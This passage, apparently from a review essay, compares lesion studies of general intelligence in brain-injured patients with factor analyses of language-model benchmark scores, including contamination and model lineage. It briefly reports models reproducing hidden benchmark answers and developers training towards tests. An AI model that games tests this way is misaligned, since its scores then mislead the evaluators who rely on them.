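The positive manifold appears even in groups made up entirely of people with brain damage. In *An integrative architecture for general intelligence and executive function*, Barbey, Colom and colleagues (2012) analysed 18 tests taken by 182 American veterans with penetrating head injuries from the Vietnam War. All the tests correlated positively. Three narrower factors accounted for 21.1% of the variation, and the general factor accounted for another 36.3%. This is slightly below the usual 40 to 60% for g, but the researchers' method tends to give g a smaller share. They found the overall structure much the same as in healthy people.

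This is less surprising given that the veterans had lost only about 3% of their brain volume on average, so many of the differences in their scores probably existed before they were injured. It still means that a strong general factor in a group cannot rule out a severe dissociation in one of its members, because a correlation summarises the ordinary causes of difference in a group, which don't include an injury to one part of one person's brain.

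### Where brain damage lowers g

If g depended only on how well the whole brain works, the location of an injury should not matter much. This was roughly true of Lashley's rats, whose performance in complex mazes depended on how much cortex they had lost. Researchers have since tested the idea in people by lesion mapping. They divide brain scans into small cubes, called voxels, and for each voxel compare the scores of patients whose injury includes it with those of patients whose injury does not.

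Gläscher, Rudrauf and colleagues (2010), in *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping*, did this with 241 patients. Low g was associated with damage to a restricted network in the frontal and parietal lobes, including white matter, the nerve fibres that connect brain regions. Ralph Adolphs, one of the researchers, said in a Caltech news release that the study could instead have found that g "doesn't depend on specific brain areas at all".

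Barbey and colleagues found a similar network, mostly in the left hemisphere, among the 182 veterans. They also measured executive function, the ability to plan, switch between tasks and control one's attention. Scores for g and executive function correlated at 0.87, and damage to largely the same areas lowered both.

These results count against any theory in which the elements behind g are spread evenly through the brain, but they don't show whether the network contains one general ability or several processes that lie close together. Barbey and colleagues propose that the network integrates and controls information from elsewhere in the brain, which would fit a common cause. But process overlap theory also predicts the strong link with executive function. White matter damage makes the two explanations even harder to tell apart, because an injury to a major bundle of fibres can disrupt many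 separate abilities at once.

Language is another possible explanation. Regions that support language lie next to regions that support problem-solving, and frontal lobe damage often affects both. Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues (2018), in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, tried to separate the two effects in 80 patients. They used scans of healthy people to map the multiple-demand system, which becomes more active during many kinds of difficult task, and the language system, which responds more to sentences than to lists of made-up words. They then estimated how much of each system each patient had lost.

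Woolgar and colleagues had no intelligence scores from before the injuries, so they estimated each patient's earlier fluid intelligence from age and a measure of acquired knowledge, then subtracted the estimate from the patient's current score. They also tested verbal fluency by asking patients to list as many words as they could beginning with a given letter, and removed the part of this score that fluid intelligence predicted. The table gives the correlation between the amount of damage and each result, so a negative number means more damage went with worse performance.

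| | Damage to multiple-demand system | Damage to language system |
|---|---|---|
| Change in fluid intelligence | −0.30 | 0.04 |
| Verbal fluency, with fluid intelligence removed | 0.17 | −0.28 |

The two negative correlations were statistically significant and the two positive ones were not. Woolgar and colleagues call this a double dissociation. It is a group-level version of the pattern that H.M. and K.F. showed, with fluid intelligence as one of the two abilities. In an earlier, 2010 analysis of the same patients, the same researchers had found that damage to the frontal or parietal lobes predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, while damage to the temporal lobes did not.

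The effects are modest. A correlation of −0.30 accounts for about 9% of the variation between patients, so the extent of the damage only weakly predicts how any one patient will do. Woolgar and colleagues also excluded people with obvious aphasia, so it is harder to conclude from their study that language damage doesn't affect fluid intelligence.

Researchers disagree on the details of the map. Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022), in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, compared 227 patients with 165 healthy people and found impaired fluid intelligence only in patients with frontal damage, with greater impairment when the damage was on the right. Barbey and colleagues had linked g mostly to regions on the left, and Woolgar and colleagues had found a role for the parietal lobes. The choice of tests may explain some of the disagreement. Barbey and colleagues derived g from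 the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, which includes vocabulary and general knowledge, so their g is not the same as fluid intelligence.

### Two reasons for the same low score

Almost every test measures g as well as something narrower, so a low score can have more than one cause. *Cognition disconnected* (Sozer, Griffis and colleagues, 2026) describes two patients from a group of 473 who had taken up to 23 tests. Both had low scores for visuospatial ability, which includes copying figures and judging the angles of lines, but one had right-hemisphere damage and average g, while the other had left-hemisphere damage and low g.

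Sozer and colleagues separated the two causes with a bifactor model, in which each test depends on g and at least one narrower ability, and g and the narrower abilities are all uncorrelated. After they removed g, the first patient's visuospatial score was still low, so a specific problem had caused that patient's poor results on those tests. The second patient's score was no longer low, which meant the cause was a general problem.

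They then mapped which injuries lowered each narrower ability, before and after removing g from the scores. Removing g made the maps for different abilities overlap less. For example, poor verbal memory was at first linked to injuries across a wide area of the left hemisphere, but after they removed g, it was linked mainly to injuries in and around the inner temporal lobe. This fits what surgeons had learned from H.M.

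The bifactor model forces the abilities to be uncorrelated, so some reduction in overlap was expected. But adjusting for age or injury size did not have the same effect, and the memory result agrees with independent evidence. So the residual, the part of a score that g does not predict, can contain real information about a particular ability that a researcher would discard by keeping only g.

### Superior IQ with poor problem-solving

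In *Fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, Duncan, Burgess and Emslie (1995) gave standard tests of fluid intelligence to patients with frontal damage and superior Wechsler IQs. The patients scored 20 to 60 points lower on these tests than on the Wechsler scale. Someone with a Wechsler IQ of 130 and a gap of 40 points, for instance, would be below average at solving new problems. Many psychologists had taken the fact that some frontal patients keep a high IQ as strong evidence that g does not depend on the frontal lobes, a conclusion the paper disputes.

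Patients earn points on the Wechsler scale for words and facts they learned before the injury, and they may keep this knowledge after losing much of their ability to reason about something new. In healthy people the difference between knowledge and reasoning rarely matters, because those who reason well have usually learned more. After frontal damage, two measures that normally agree can give very different results.

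Duncan and colleagues argue that fluid intelligence is closer to g, and that the Wechsler IQ was therefore the misleading measure. Which measure is closer to g depends partly on the test battery. In Barbey and colleagues' study of veterans, the loadings on the general factor were 0.63 for vocabulary and 0.60 for matrix reasoning, a typical test of fluid intelligence. Those loadings would give little reason to prefer either test as a measure of g.

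However, when researchers compared 80 patients with prefrontal damage to 80 similar patients with damage elsewhere, they did not find that prefrontal damage impaired matrix reasoning more than other damage did. The 20-to-60-point gaps show that a person can have a superior IQ and poor fluid intelligence, but they may not be typical of patients with frontal damage.

### Patient E.V.R.

In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient known as E.V.R., who had lost tissue from the lower and inner parts of both frontal lobes in an operation. His behaviour changed profoundly and stayed that way for eight years. He could no longer meet his personal or professional responsibilities, yet his measured intelligence was superior and he showed no impairment on other neuropsychological tests. Patients with damage to other parts of the frontal lobes did not show the same change.

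E.V.R.'s IQ probably summarized his test results accurately. But the tests consisted of short, well-defined problems, and he had difficulty running his own life, where nobody sets the problem or says when it is finished. Barbey and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their battery, which did not cover social or emotional abilities.

A better measure of g might not have helped. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* summarises earlier studies of patients with frontal injuries, Parkinson's disease and frontotemporal dementia. Patients did worse than healthy people on several standard tests of executive function, including card sorting, but the difference disappeared once the researchers took fluid intelligence into account. Fluid intelligence did not explain the patients' worse performance on multitasking tests, which require a person to keep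 an overall goal in mind while working on smaller ones. Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022), in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, likewise note that complex, lifelike tasks can detect problems that the standard tests miss.

E.V.R.'s failures at work and at home were plain to see, but because his intelligence scores were superior, people concluded that he was faking.

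## Is there a general factor in language models?

Psychologists found g by giving many people the same battery of tests and correlating the scores. Researchers now do the same with language models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests.

### Models as test-takers

The researchers start with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They convert each score to standard deviations from its benchmark's average, so that hard and easy benchmarks count equally, and then correlate every pair of columns. A factor analysis of those correlations estimates how many dimensions the benchmarks share and how strongly each benchmark loads on them. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call the analogy with people mathematical rather than cognitive. The method works on any table of scores, so researchers can use it without assuming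 that models think as people do.

Models are an odd sample, however. Krakauer points out that developers design each new model to beat earlier ones, train their models on overlapping text from the internet, and optimise for well-known benchmarks. Many models are also near-copies, because anyone can download an open model, train it a little further and publish it under a new name. Twenty versions of one model therefore provide less evidence than twenty independent subjects would.

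### The early studies

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) compared 29 models, including several versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), this was the first factor analysis of language models' capabilities.

Scores on the tasks mostly correlated positively, with a mean correlation of 0.56, but Burnell and colleagues concluded that three factors described them best. The first, which they called comprehension, covers tasks such as summarising a news article or answering questions about a passage, and it accounted for 33% of the variation. The second, language modelling, is predicting the next piece of a text, and it accounted for 31%. The third, reasoning, covers mathematics problems and pattern puzzles, and it accounted for 17%.

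Some pairs of models ranked in opposite orders on these factors. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 3.58 on reasoning and 0.47 on language modelling, where zero is the average. GPT-NeoX, an open model, scored −0.30 and 1.22. H.M. and K.F. showed a similar pattern, each doing better than the other on one kind of memory. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, may partly explain the models' opposite rankings. Instruction-tuned models tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at predicting ordinary text (−0.50).

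The three-factor solution, based on only 29 models, fitted the data poorly. It scored 0.70 on a standard index of fit, where researchers usually want at least 0.95. A Bayesian analysis, which is better suited to small samples, produced nearly the same three factors.

The three factors were correlated, so there could still be a general factor behind them. Comprehension correlated 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, while reasoning and language modelling correlated 0.22. Spearman's one-factor model reproduces these correlations if the loadings on the general factor are about 1.0 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.43 for language modelling. The general factor would then be almost identical to comprehension. This calculation is only illustrative, because the true value of the 0.22 correlation could be anywhere from −0.14 to 0.53.

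Later in 2023, David Ilić analysed 1,232 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face, and found that a single factor accounted for 85% of the variation. Ilić and the psychologist Gilles Gignac then did a more careful study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face and removed those that seemed too similar to others, which left 591. Two larger samples, with looser rules about similarity, gave much the same results.

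They used 12 tests, most of them made from parts of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects. All the correlations between the tests were positive, from 0.35 to 0.99, with a mean of 0.73. In people, the mean correlation between mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50.

Ilić and Gignac expected four narrower abilities beneath the general one: reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. A statistical model with those four abilities did not give a usable solution, and a model with a single factor fitted poorly. An acceptable fit required a general factor, a second factor for the knowledge and reading tests, and extra links between three pairs of very similar tests. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. The mathematics tests did not form a separate factor, and one of them had the highest loading on the general factor,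 at 0.96.

The higher correlations in models could partly reflect better measurement. People get tired, so human tests are short, whereas a model can answer thousands of questions. Random error lowers correlations, and longer tests have less of it. To check this, Ilić and Gignac looked only at the six tests with 52 questions or fewer. The mean correlation fell to 0.63, which is still higher than in people. The narrow range of tests could also have raised the correlations, since none of the 12 involved shapes or space. But in people, even the similar verbal parts of the Wechsler scales correlate only 0.55 to 0.60, so narrowness is probably not the whole explanation either.

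*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) reports similar difficulties with the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, where attempts to improve the fit often failed. The second version, which used different benchmarks, had a clearer structure and appeared to rank models on a single characteristic resembling general intelligence.

### Ability, achievement or intelligence?

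Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" rather than "intelligence", partly because they lacked spatial tests. Their other reason comes from Gignac and Szodorai's earlier paper, *Defining Intelligence*, which defines artificial intelligence as a system's greatest capacity to complete new tasks. By that definition, a high score on questions like those in the training data may show only that the model has learned the material. *Defining Intelligence* argues that current ways of training and testing AI can be expected to produce "artificial achievement or expertise" instead of intelligence.

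The distinction is similar to the one between crystallised and fluid intelligence in people. Most of the 12 tests resemble school exams, so they are not well suited to separating the two. Krakauer says that Ilić and Gignac decided in favour of achievement, but they write in their abstract that the question "remains to be determined".

Calling the general factor a capacity for new problems implies that it should help a model even with narrow tasks its developers never considered. Calling it achievement would instead fit Epoch AI's suggestion that scores rise together because developers work on many fields at once.

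### One factor or eight?

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* reports the largest recent analysis, covering 156 models and ten benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. The researchers chose how many factors to keep using parallel analysis, which keeps only those stronger than random data would produce, and found support for only one.

The highest loading was 0.94, for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The lowest was 0.77, for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Multiplying these loadings gives the correlation that the one-factor model predicts between the two benchmarks, about 0.72. The factor accounts for 59% of the variation on Humanity's Last Exam (0.77 squared). The researchers took the high loadings as a sign that popular benchmarks overlap, and built a battery of neuropsychological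 tests to measure something different.

These loadings imply an average correlation of 0.75 between pairs of the ten benchmarks, close to Epoch AI's median pairwise correlation of 0.73.

Maimon and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They tested 60 models on 44 tasks and described the results with eight factors, including long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning. Tasks with the same format did not always load on the same factor. GPQA and TriviaQA are both question-answering tasks, but GPQA loaded on graduate-level reasoning and TriviaQA on long-document comprehension. Two models with almost equal ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, had clearly different profiles across the eight factors.

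However, their method could not have produced a general factor with narrower ones beneath it. They required the eight factors to be uncorrelated and then rotated them, redrawing the dimensions so that each task loads mainly on a few. This kind of rotation spreads any general factor across all eight. Thurstone's method made g seem to disappear from human test scores in much the same way.

The number of factors, eight, is also partly a choice. Maimon and colleagues decided how many to keep using a common rule of thumb, the Kaiser criterion, and a target of 85% of the variation. They do not claim that eight is the uniquely correct number. Krakauer notes that the Kaiser criterion tends to keep too many factors when the sample is small. Maimon and colleagues' evidence that models with the same overall rating can have different profiles does not depend on the exact number.

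### Krakauer's rise and fall of the general factor

Most of these studies treat all the models as one group. Krakauer asked whether the general factor has changed over time. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, but only 42% of the possible scores were available.

Eight of the benchmarks had enough scores in common to correlate every pair. All 28 correlations were positive, from 0.42 to 0.96, with a mean of 0.82. Krakauer then analysed 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming problems). He calculated the first principal component, the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. It accounted for 90% of that variation.

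As with Epoch AI's correlations, the wide spread of release dates inflates this figure. Krakauer therefore predicted each score from the model's release date and analysed how far the actual score was above or below the prediction. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so models that did well for their date on one benchmark still usually did well for their date on the others.

He also divided the models into four periods. He dropped GPQA Diamond for this comparison because fewer models had scores on it.

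| Period | Models | Mean correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period began with reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. The second component rose from about 6% of the variation at the peak to about 35% in the last period. Krakauer suggests that it separates models that are good at searching for a solution from those that are good at recalling knowledge. In his account, all the developers followed the same approach until early 2024, building larger models and training them on more data, and then began to specialise.

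But the last period has only four models, which is far too few to establish this. With four models, an observed correlation of 0.43 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.9 to 0.98. Krakauer acknowledges that he could not run a significance test on this group. His test for the other groups shows that a 64% share is weak evidence in a small sample. He shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models, which removes any real relationship between benchmarks, and recalculated the first component. With seven models, 5% of the shuffles gave a share of at least 64%, and with four models chance would produce a share that high more often.

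The earlier decline has somewhat better support. On all five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92% between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% between April and September 2024. Krakauer regards this as real divergence because the later models appeared within about six months of each other and had little time to improve together. His tests show that both groups had a general factor, but not that it was weaker in the second. Each group also had only seven models, and with so few, an observed correlation of 0.90 could reflect a true value as low as 0.46.

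When Krakauer instead added the models one at a time to a single growing group, the first component's share on four benchmarks never fell below 90%. It peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%. A statistical test identified a turning point in early 2024, but he cautions that successive results use nearly all the same data and that the test cannot distinguish a change in structure from a steady trend. He thinks the early models hide the later decline because they scored low on everything.

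The 156-model analysis is a better guide to the period since reasoning models arrived. It includes recent benchmarks, such as the 2025 edition of a mathematics competition, and found only one factor. If reasoning models had caused the general factor to lose much of its strength by splitting it up, a second factor should have appeared. The result is compatible with a modest decline in the general factor.

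Krakauer emphasizes another change most, which he calls a rotation of the general factor. When he added DeepSeek V3 to the five-benchmark group, the weights that define the first component turned by 6.4 degrees, much further than for most other models. He reads this as a change in what it means for a model to be generally capable. But the old and new weights are still almost identical, with a similarity of 0.994, where 1 means identical. Removing DeepSeek V3 from the full sample turned the weights by 5.6 degrees, so the change comes largely from one model.

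### A coding benchmark and a knowledge benchmark

One of Krakauer's correlations was only 0.04, between scores on HumanEval, the programming benchmark, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. He takes this to suggest that writing code and answering hard knowledge questions are nearly independent.

If programming ability is separate from other abilities, a model could be excellent at programming and ordinary at everything else, which would matter a great deal for cyber risk. But only nine models had scores on all six benchmarks in that comparison, so the observed correlation of 0.04 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.64 to 0.69.

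The choice of models may also have lowered the correlation between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro is fairly new, so mostly recent models have scores on it. Recent models tend to do well on HumanEval, which leaves little room for their scores to differ. When the sample included older models, HumanEval scores correlated closely with scores on the original MMLU and the other core benchmarks.

### What remains after removing the general factor

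To look for narrower abilities, Krakauer subtracted the first component from the scores on the five benchmarks and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations became negative, with a mean of −0.24. He concludes that, apart from the general factor, models gain one ability at the expense of another.

The negative average correlation comes mostly from the arithmetic. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so subtracting it is much like subtracting each model's own average. A model's five remainders must then add up to roughly zero, so if one is positive, others have to be negative. For five benchmarks with remainders of similar size, the mean correlation has to be −1 ÷ (5 − 1) = −0.25 whether or not any trade-off exists, and Krakauer's figure is almost exactly that.

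The pattern of positive and negative pairs is more informative. After the subtraction, MATH correlated 0.59 with GPQA Diamond and GSM8K correlated 0.53 with HumanEval, but GSM8K correlated −0.80 with GPQA Diamond. The adjustment for release date, which does not force any correlation to be negative, showed the same grouping. After that adjustment, GSM8K correlated 0.90 with HumanEval but only 0.47 with GPQA Diamond. Difficult reasoning and routine step-by-step work therefore seem to be partly separate in these models, although both improve with general capability.

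### Why the percentages are not comparable

The studies differ in too many ways for a comparison of their results to show that the general factor has shrunk from 85% to 66%, or grown to 75%.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis, correlated factors | Three factors: 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis, general factor plus a narrower one | General factor: 66% |
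| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Factor analysis, uncorrelated factors | Eight factors |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | One factor: 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | First component: 90%, or 77% after adjusting for date |

Factor analysis models only the variation that benchmarks share, whereas a principal component also includes some of the variation specific to each benchmark. The first principal component therefore accounts for a larger share of the variation than a general factor does, especially when there are few benchmarks. If every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.73, a one-factor model attributes 73% of the variation to the general factor, however many benchmarks there are. The first principal component's share is (1 + 0.73 × (*k* − 1)) ÷ *k*, where *k* is the number of benchmarks. This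 is 80% for four benchmarks and 76% for ten. Even if four benchmarks were completely uncorrelated, the first component would still account for 25% of the variation.

For Krakauer's models from April to September 2024, the mean correlation between benchmarks was 0.73 and the first component explained 80% of the variance, as this formula predicts. For the 156 models, the average predicted correlation was 0.75 and the factor explained 75% of the variance. The share explained was lower for the 156 models even though their benchmarks agreed slightly more.

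The results of any factor analysis also depend on the tasks in it, as Burnell and colleagues warn. Three of Ilić and Gignac's tests covered different areas of knowledge but correlated 0.98 or 0.99 with each other, so they were almost one test counted three times. A battery with many such near-duplicates will have a large first factor. Burnell and colleagues included four tests of predicting text, which is why a language modelling factor could appear in their results. The ten benchmarks in the 156-model analysis do not include a dedicated test of writing exploits or of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, so the 75% is not direct evidence about either.

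A wide range of models also raises the share of variance that general capability explains. Suppose that general capability accounts for 75% of the variance in benchmark scores and other influences account for 25%. If the leading models have half the full group's standard deviation in general capability, its contribution among them falls to a quarter, from 75 units of variance to 18.75. Other influences still contribute 25, so general capability's share drops to 18.75 ÷ 43.75, or 43%, even though neither the models nor the benchmark has changed. A factor that looks dominant across small and large models may therefore be much less useful for telling the leading models apart.

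Missing scores are harder to correct for because they are not missing at random. Developers stop reporting old benchmarks once their models get nearly full marks, which is why Krakauer had complete results for only four models from his last period. Most of his scores also came from developers' own reports, and developers may leave out benchmarks on which their models did badly. Analyses that require complete results could therefore miss some of the most uneven models. Epoch AI did not need complete results for its median of 0.73 because it compared two benchmarks at a time, but each comparison involved a different set of models. The median is also a correlation between rankings rather than a share of variation.

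Even correlations computed from complete data would reveal little about one unusual model. If two benchmarks correlate 0.75 across 156 models, adding a model that scores three standard deviations above average on the first and one below average on the second lowers the correlation only to about 0.71.

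## What the general factor in models does and does not mean

Unlike the schoolboys Spearman tested, language models are designed to do well on tests by developers who know most of those tests in advance. The models also have common ancestors and differ enormously in scale. All of this can make benchmark scores correlate even if no single ability lies behind them.

### Models with common ancestors

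*PhyloLM* (2024) describes a way to detect which models are related using only their outputs. It uses a technique from population genetics to compare the words that models produce after the same opening text and arrange the models in a family tree.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. In one dataset, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random. In a second dataset of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models agreed more if they shared a developer or an underlying design. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer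 in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

Ancestry cannot explain all of this agreement. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people choose them too. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies, perhaps because the few questions that strong models miss tend to be misleading.

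The results of a factor analysis can depend on how researchers treat multiple entries for the same model. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a public leaderboard that can list the same model several times, with different settings for how long it reasons. Ninety-six entries had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Across these entries, the first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the three captured together. When Zhu kept only one entry per model, 89 remained, and the first factor's share rose to 90.2%.

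### Scale as a common cause

Larger models trained on more data do better on most tests. This alone can produce a strong correlation between two otherwise unrelated abilities.

Suppose that a model's ability in mathematics equals its scale plus an independent amount *m*, and its ability to write exploits equals its scale plus another independent amount *e*. Across models, *m* and *e* each have a variance of 1 (variance is the square of the standard deviation). Scale is all that the two abilities share, so their correlation is:

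variance of scale ÷ (variance of scale + 1)

Among models of very different sizes, scale might have a variance of 4, which gives a correlation of 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. If the models are similar in size and the variance is 0.25, the correlation is only 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 0.2.

Predictions of exploit writing from mathematics are less accurate in the first group, despite its higher correlation. They are typically off by about 1.3, the square root of 5 × (1 − 0.8²), compared with about 1.1 in the second group, the square root of 1.25 × (1 − 0.2²). The first group's correlation is high because its models differ so much that an error of 1.3 is small by comparison. If a developer trains one model specially on exploits and raises its *e* by 3, its mathematics does not change.

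Psychologists have a similar problem with age. Older children know more words and have bigger feet, so vocabulary and foot size correlate in any group of children of mixed ages. Spearman adjusted his exam results for age before he calculated his correlations.

Researchers can adjust for a language model's release date, which companies publish more often than its size. In Krakauer's data, release date accounted for from 47% of the variation on GSM8K to 72% on GPQA Diamond. When Zhu removed the effect of date from the 96 entries, the first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The sample is too small to estimate this change precisely, and the true value could be anything from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33. The usual statistical test supported a single factor both before and after the adjustment.

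As Zhu points out, later models really are better, and adjusting for date removes some of that progress. The adjustment therefore does not show that the rest of the factor was an illusion. Whether to adjust depends on the comparison. An evaluator asking whether a small old model is as dangerous as a large new one should keep the differences in scale. But an evaluator who suspects that a new model has an unusual skill for its generation is comparing models of similar scale, where the correlation may be much closer to 0.2 than to 0.8.

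Zhu also tested how well the other benchmarks predict one left out of the calculation, using four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work as targets. A plain average of the other eleven accounted for 77% of the variation on the hidden benchmark, with a typical error of about half a standard deviation. Three factors did slightly better, at 81%, although the usual test had supported only one. The advantage held for simple linear predictions but reversed for methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate on these benchmarks. So a single number accounts for most of the variation, but the scores probably contain some useful information that it leaves out.

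### Training towards the tests

A developer who knows which benchmarks customers look at can train a model to do well on them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some base models, which are trained only to predict text, reproduced complete benchmark questions and reference answers that were not in their input. In another experiment, the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for a task about musical harmony. The model gave all four vocal ranges that a hidden test checks, although the instructions did not contain them.

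Artificial training data adds to the problem of leaked questions. Developers now train on large amounts of it, and *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence* points out that this data can closely resemble a benchmark without including any of its questions. The usual checks look for copies or near-copies, so they miss it. Models trained this way may do much worse when the task changes slightly.

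Training towards a single benchmark should lower its correlation with the others, because the model improves on that one alone, but training towards all the popular benchmarks raises the correlations among them. A company with the money and the will to prepare for one well-known test probably prepares for the rest too, so part of the general factor may measure how thoroughly developers prepare their models for these tests. That part would not predict skills outside the usual tests.

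One remedy is to give every model the same practice before the test. If a model's lead then disappears, the model was probably just more familiar with the task. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) warns that results on reasoning tasks can depend heavily on the choice of practice material, and proposes a method that needs no separate training set.

### Separating size from ability

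In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at the University of Oxford, Ryan Kearns argued that earlier studies had mistaken model size for an ability. Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 sets of multiple-choice questions from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard. The tasks include detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them. The models ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion weights.

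The correlations between scores on the 19 tasks were all positive, with a mean of 0.64. Kearns then predicted each score from the model's size and correlated the residuals. The mean fell to 0.48, and a few pairs became slightly negative. Size therefore explains part of the agreement between tasks, but most of it remains.

The thesis then proposes a "structured capabilities model", which has three parts.

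1. Each task score depends on a few underlying abilities, plus an error specific to that task. Ordinary factor analysis makes the same assumption.
2. Each ability depends partly on the logarithm of the model's size, so that going from 1 to 10 billion weights counts as much as going from 10 to 100 billion. The rest of the ability is independent of size.
3. A formula adjusts the scores for guessing and for the ceiling at 100%. It divides the distance above chance by the distance below a perfect score, then takes the logarithm. On a task with two options, a score of 75% becomes log(0.25 ÷ 0.25) = 0, 90% becomes log(0.40 ÷ 0.10) ≈ 1.4, and 99% becomes log(0.49 ÷ 0.01) ≈ 3.9. Moving from 90% to 99% thus counts for more than moving from 75% to 90%.

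With unadjusted scores and no information about model size, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors shared, and the next for 16%. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first covers mostly simple tasks, such as counting objects. The second covers reasoning and a feel for language. The third covers keeping track of several steps and appears mostly in the largest models. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in the unadjusted scores was an illusory stand-in for size.

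The results do not support such a strong conclusion. Kearns also analysed the adjusted scores without including size, and the split was almost the same (41%, 37% and 14%). So the formula in the third step seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and including size made little difference. Size also accounted for only 47% of the variation in the dominant factor. A measure of scale that included the amount and quality of training data might account for more.

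The three new factors don't rule out a general factor above them either. Model size accounts for about 38% of the variation in the first and 55% in the second, which by itself would make them correlate at roughly 0.46 (the square root of 0.38 × 0.55). The separate abilities Thurstone found in people also correlated, and further analysis of those correlations produced g again.

### How well the new model predicts

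Kearns tested the structured model by hiding one task at a time and estimating every model's abilities from the other 18. He then used the 80% of models that scored lowest on the hidden task to estimate how scores on it related to those abilities, and predicted the scores of the top 20% from that relationship. For comparison, he also predicted those scores from principal components and from size alone. The table gives the average squared error on the adjusted scale, so lower is better.

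| Prediction based on | All 19 tasks | Without Temporal sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.16 | 0.89 |
| Principal components | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Size alone | 3.56 | 2.35 |

The structured model beat principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant. About 70% of its average advantage came from one task, Temporal sequences, on which all three methods did worst. These results provide little evidence that the structured model is a better guide to new tasks.

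Both methods that used other test scores did far better than size alone. Those scores would have added little if they reflected only size, so what models have in common across these tasks is more than their number of weights.

The large error on Temporal sequences shows that extrapolation can fail. The task is one of the multi-step tasks that mostly the largest models can do, and weaker models' performance on it was a poor guide to that of the strongest. Forecasting a dangerous skill from models that do not yet have it presents the same difficulty.

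### Do theories of human ability apply at all?

Kearns also warns against applying a whole theory of human abilities to language models. Ilić and Gignac tried to fit four human-style abilities and failed, which supports the warning. Even the idea of a "population" of models is doubtful, since companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and the set of models in use changes so quickly that a factor found one year may not appear the next.

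Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, goes much further and calls applying such theories to models a "category error". Reddy tested leading models on four of the broad abilities in Carroll's hierarchy and scored each answer twice, once by exact match with the expected answer and once by asking a second language model whether it was right. Across 1,800 answers, the two scores correlated at only 0.175, which Reddy takes as proof that human frameworks do not fit machines.

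A scoring fault is a much more likely explanation. On the knowledge questions, every model scored 100% by exact match but only 25% to 62% from the judge. An answer identical to the expected one should also satisfy the judge. In Reddy's own example, a long but correct answer about the capital of France scores 0 by exact match and full marks from the judge. If exact matching is that strict, its scores should be lower than the judge's.

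Another reply to Reddy is that factor analysis needs only a table of scores. One could calculate a factor from cars' scores for speed, power and braking without making the mistake of calling it "intelligence".

The reply justifies the factor only as a description of the models in the table. Using the factor to predict an untested skill also means assuming that whatever made the scores correlate will continue to do so, even in a model with specialised training.

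### A second dimension called "Claudiness"

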